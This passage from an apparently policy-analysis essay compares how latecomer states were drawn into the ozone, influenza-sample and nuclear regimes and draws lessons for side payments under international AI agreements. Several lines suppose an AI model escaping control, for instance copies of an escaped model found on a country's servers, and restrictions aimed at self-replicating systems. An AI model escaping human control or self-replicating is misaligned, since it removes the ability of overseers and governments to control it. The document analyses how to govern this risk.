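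The treaty's members met in London in June 1990 and agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. They also strengthened the duty to transfer substitute technologies. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) highlights another concession, a change to the voting rules. Members could already tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote that bound everyone, but after London such a vote also needed a majority of the developing countries. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

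Trade was another reason to join. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and China wanted to keep exporting refrigerators. Pfluger concludes that the payments and the threat of sanctions together outweighed every reason the two countries had to refuse. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that the shared danger persuaded them.

Some poorer countries joined before the fund existed. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* shows that Kenya, the Maldives, Nigeria and Uganda were already members when the London meeting opened, while Malawi and Bangladesh were not. Countries with little CFC industry had less to give up, and the original treaty already promised them extra time and some help. The fund mattered most for countries that could have ruined the agreement by refusing to join.

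After joining, developing countries largely kept their promises. By 2011 they had cut their use of ozone-depleting substances by more than 87%, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Success in the making* (2012). The worldwide cut is now 99.5%. The fund has provided more than $3.8 billion since 1991 and now also helps these countries replace hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that warm the climate.

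Donors have recently been less generous. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that an expert panel estimated the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money. The Ozone Secretariat considers this adequate, but it is at most 57% of the panel's estimate. If a latecomer accepts permanent restrictions in return for aid, the aid may later shrink.

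### Indonesia's influenza samples

Pandemic influenza threatens every country, but in the mid-2000s the danger from H5N1 bird flu was most visible in Indonesia, which by the end of 2006 had recorded more human deaths from it than any other country. If shared danger were enough to make states cooperate, Indonesia should have been among the most willing.

At the time, national laboratories sent virus samples for free to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The network's laboratories tracked changes in the virus and prepared strains for vaccines. Companies used those strains to make vaccines, which they sold mainly to countries that could afford to order early. The world's factories could make only a few hundred million doses of influenza vaccine a year, for more than six billion people.

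Indonesia then learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without its permission. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that Indonesia was supplying the virus for a vaccine that its own people might be unable to get. From early 2007, the country withheld most of its samples. It wanted a say in how companies used the samples and a share of the resulting vaccines.

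This was risky for Indonesia too. Without recent samples, scientists could not easily tell whether the virus was becoming resistant to drugs or whether a vaccine would work against the Indonesian strain. The government accepted this risk to its own people because it had nothing else that the vaccine-making countries needed. Other affected countries, such as Vietnam, kept sending samples, so poor access to vaccines did not always prevent cooperation.

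The dispute led to WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which member states adopted in 2011. Countries share samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. Manufacturers that receive the samples sign contracts with WHO, under which they may, for example, set aside at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine for WHO. Companies that use the network also pay about $28 million a year together, half of what the network cost to run when the framework was written. The contracts bind companies even though the framework is not a treaty.

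The framework covers only influenza. After COVID-19, governments tried to extend the idea to other diseases, and in May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a binding treaty. Participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of it as donations. But countries cannot sign the agreement until governments finish an annex with the detailed rules on sharing pathogens and benefits.

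In May 2026 governments missed their deadline for the annex and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the disagreement as largely about when a user of a sample becomes legally obliged to share the benefits. More than 80 states, mainly from Africa and a coalition called the Group for Equity, have proposed standard contracts that would create this obligation from the start. The coalition includes Indonesia, India and China. The European Union and other industrialised countries reply that strict contracts at the earliest stage could slow research and burden small companies. They also fear that users would get their samples elsewhere.

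Negotiators have also proposed two systems for holding the samples and data:

| | African countries' proposal | European Union's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls samples and raw data | The countries that provide them | Existing laboratories and databases, under common rules |
| Main priority | Binding duties on users from an early stage | Flexibility and wide participation |
| What they share | A laboratory network coordinated by WHO, with binding terms for users | The same |

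Progress has been slow. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that the September talks brought the two sides closer but produced no consensus. That month, one of the agreement's original negotiators warned that delay could endanger it (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In November, governments again promised to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

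Almost twenty years after Indonesia withheld its samples, governments have still been unable to agree on what a country should receive for sharing samples of other pathogens, even after a pandemic that killed millions in rich and poor countries alike.

### Nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, the treaty confirms their right to nuclear energy and provides for help in using it peacefully. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

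Some states gave up much more than others. Sweden and West Germany could probably have built nuclear weapons, while Malawi had no realistic way to do so. Members also gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb, which was probably worth more to many of them than the promised technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined but later withdrew and did the same.

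The nuclear powers have kept only some of their promises under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They shared nuclear technology for peaceful uses, including cancer treatment and electricity. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but no recognised nuclear power has disarmed. In 1995, the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states lost the chance to make a later renewal depend on disarmament. Members failed to agree on a final document at their review conferences in 2015 and 2022.

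Many non-nuclear states then tried a different approach. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, governments discussed what nuclear explosions would do to people, including those in countries outside the war. Fallout could cross borders, and harvests could fail on other continents. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations.

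The ban treaty's first review conference opened on 30 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged every country that had not ratified the treaty to do so, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Members wanted progress on verifying disarmament and helping the victims of nuclear weapons. They agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear tests but put off creating a trust fund to pay for this help, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

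The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the best precedent for the claim that latecomers can share an interest in controlling a technology they do not have. States with no nuclear weapons treated nuclear war as a danger to themselves, and they led the negotiations without being paid to do so. But the treaty was easy for most of them to join because they had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

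Japan and Australia have not joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, because both rely on American nuclear weapons for protection. They have stayed out even though Japan is the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack in war and Australia was the site of British nuclear tests. A latecomer that relied on an American company's AI for its economy or defence might likewise be reluctant to support a ban that the United States opposed.

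### What the cases have in common

| | Ozone layer | Pandemic influenza | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| How evenly the danger fell | Greater for pale-skinned people and outside the tropics | Every country at risk, but poor ones had less access to vaccines | Greatest for likely targets, though famine could reach bystanders |
| What latecomers stood to lose | Cheap chemicals and the factories that made them | Control over their virus samples | The option of building nuclear weapons |
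| What they asked for | Money and substitute technology | Vaccines and a say in how companies used samples | Peaceful technology and disarmament |
| What they got | Both, as well as more time | Contracts for influenza; rules for other diseases unfinished | Technology, but only partial disarmament |
| What they then did | Joined and met most targets early | Indonesia withheld samples, then pressed for wider rules | Most stayed non-nuclear; many backed a complete ban |

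What a state had to give up explains the pattern better than its exposure to the danger. China expected to suffer badly from ozone loss and stayed out, while Uganda joined early. Indonesia had the most deaths from H5N1 but withheld its samples. This also applies to rich countries. Climate change threatened the United States, but it rejected the Kyoto Protocol after supporting the Montreal Protocol. Sunstein attributes this to influential studies suggesting that Kyoto would cost Americans much more than it would save them.

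Latecomer states got the most when others needed something from them. China and India could have undone the ozone agreement, and Indonesia had virus samples that scientists could not get elsewhere. The ban treaty's supporters had no similar power over the nuclear states, which have kept their weapons.

For now, most latecomers are in a similar position on AI, since their restraint does little to reduce the risk and frontier powers have little reason to pay for it. That could change if, for example, a country found copies of an escaped model on its servers. Other governments would urgently want the logs and files, just as scientists wanted Indonesia's samples. A government that had been refused access to good AI models might bargain over those logs and files. It would be safer to agree in advance on what each side owes the other.

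### How AI differs

Experts disagree far more about the probability of losing control of AI than they now do about the causes of ozone loss. But governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the ozone hole they had measured over Antarctica. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. As the evidence improved, members changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996, without having to renegotiate the treaty.

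An AI agreement could work the same way, beginning with incident reports and tests and adding restrictions if models came closer to escaping control. Latecomers would have good reason to ask for the voting rule from London, so that frontier powers could not tighten the limits without the support of most developing countries. However, this approach needs early warning signs, because it would be too late to change the rules if the first clear evidence were a permanent loss of control.

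AI also spreads much faster than the earlier technologies. A country needs years and large facilities to build a nuclear weapon, but someone can copy a model's weights in hours. China took about four years to join the ozone agreement and India about five. Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 and have until May 2027 to finish its annex. Several generations of AI models could appear in that time. Side payments may therefore need to be ready before latecomers become a source of risk.

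The benefits of AI are also harder to replace than those of CFCs. DeSombre calls the ozone agreement "remarkably particular", because the chemicals had limited uses and industry could develop substitutes. Pfluger adds that consumers did not care which coolant their refrigerator used as long as it worked. But a country that gave up the most capable AI might have no other way to get some of its benefits, such as faster medical research. If a red line affected only self-replicating systems, countries could use ordinary AI products instead. The side payment would have to be larger if the red line blocked a larger number of useful systems.

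Checking compliance with an AI agreement would be harder too. Scientists can check what governments report about banned gases by measuring those gases in the air. In November 2026, the Montreal Protocol's members were still trying to explain why measured emissions of HFC-23, a coolant by-product, did not match the reported figures. Air measurements can't detect a secret training run, so an AI agreement would depend more heavily on inspections and records of chips. A latecomer that joined because others had promised restraint would find it harder to know whether they were keeping the promise.

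### Side payments in current AI proposals

Money counts as a side payment only if a state has to join the agreement to get it. This is why the fund set up in London mattered to China and India, which had to accept limits on CFCs to benefit from it. Most of the AI funding now under discussion is ordinary development aid. It could help a country use AI safely, but it gives the country no extra reason to accept a red line.

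| Proposal | What latecomers would get | Linked to safety rules? | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement | Broad access to AI's benefits | Yes, but it does not set out terms | None attached |
| *Chips for Peace* | A share of the benefits of frontier AI | Yes | None attached |
| UN global fund for AI | Skills, data and computing power | No | Voluntary; target of $3 billion |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | Investment in African AI | No | Much of it still to be raised |

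*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, comes closest to the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of AI with other countries. They would also use their control over chips to stop states outside the arrangement from building dangerous systems. Latecomers would have a reward for joining and a reason to fear staying out, as China and India did in 1990. But the proposal has no budget, and the United States, which is expected to lead it, suddenly cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models in June 2026.

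The United Nations has concentrated on voluntary finance. Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global AI fund with a target of $3 billion, and in July 2026 the South Centre was still asking governments to create one. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, argues that "no nation can remain unaffected" by AI's risks and cites a UN report on voluntary ways to pay for AI skills and infrastructure. Rich members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, each have an agreed share of its fund to pay, so recipients have a clearer idea of how much money to expect.

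The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme have come closer to starting projects. Their AI 10 Billion Initiative was moving into implementation in October 2026, starting with five countries, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026). It still had to raise much of its funding. Countries will not have to accept limits on dangerous AI to take part.

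A state therefore could not get money from any of these proposals by accepting a red line. Shared equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, $3 billion would give each about $22 million. That could pay for training officials and testing models in local languages, but it is less than a sixth of the estimated cost of one training run of 10²⁶ calculations.

Compensation does not have to be cash. Under the influenza framework, manufacturers that want virus samples promise vaccines in return. In a similar arrangement for AI, companies that wanted to sell in member states could reserve some of their computing power for hospitals and universities there. Frontier powers could promise members notice before cutting off a model. A country that mainly feared losing access might value this promise more than its share of a fund. But a supplier could withdraw the promise more easily than it could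 take back a vaccine already in a national stockpile, so the country would want the promise in a binding contract.
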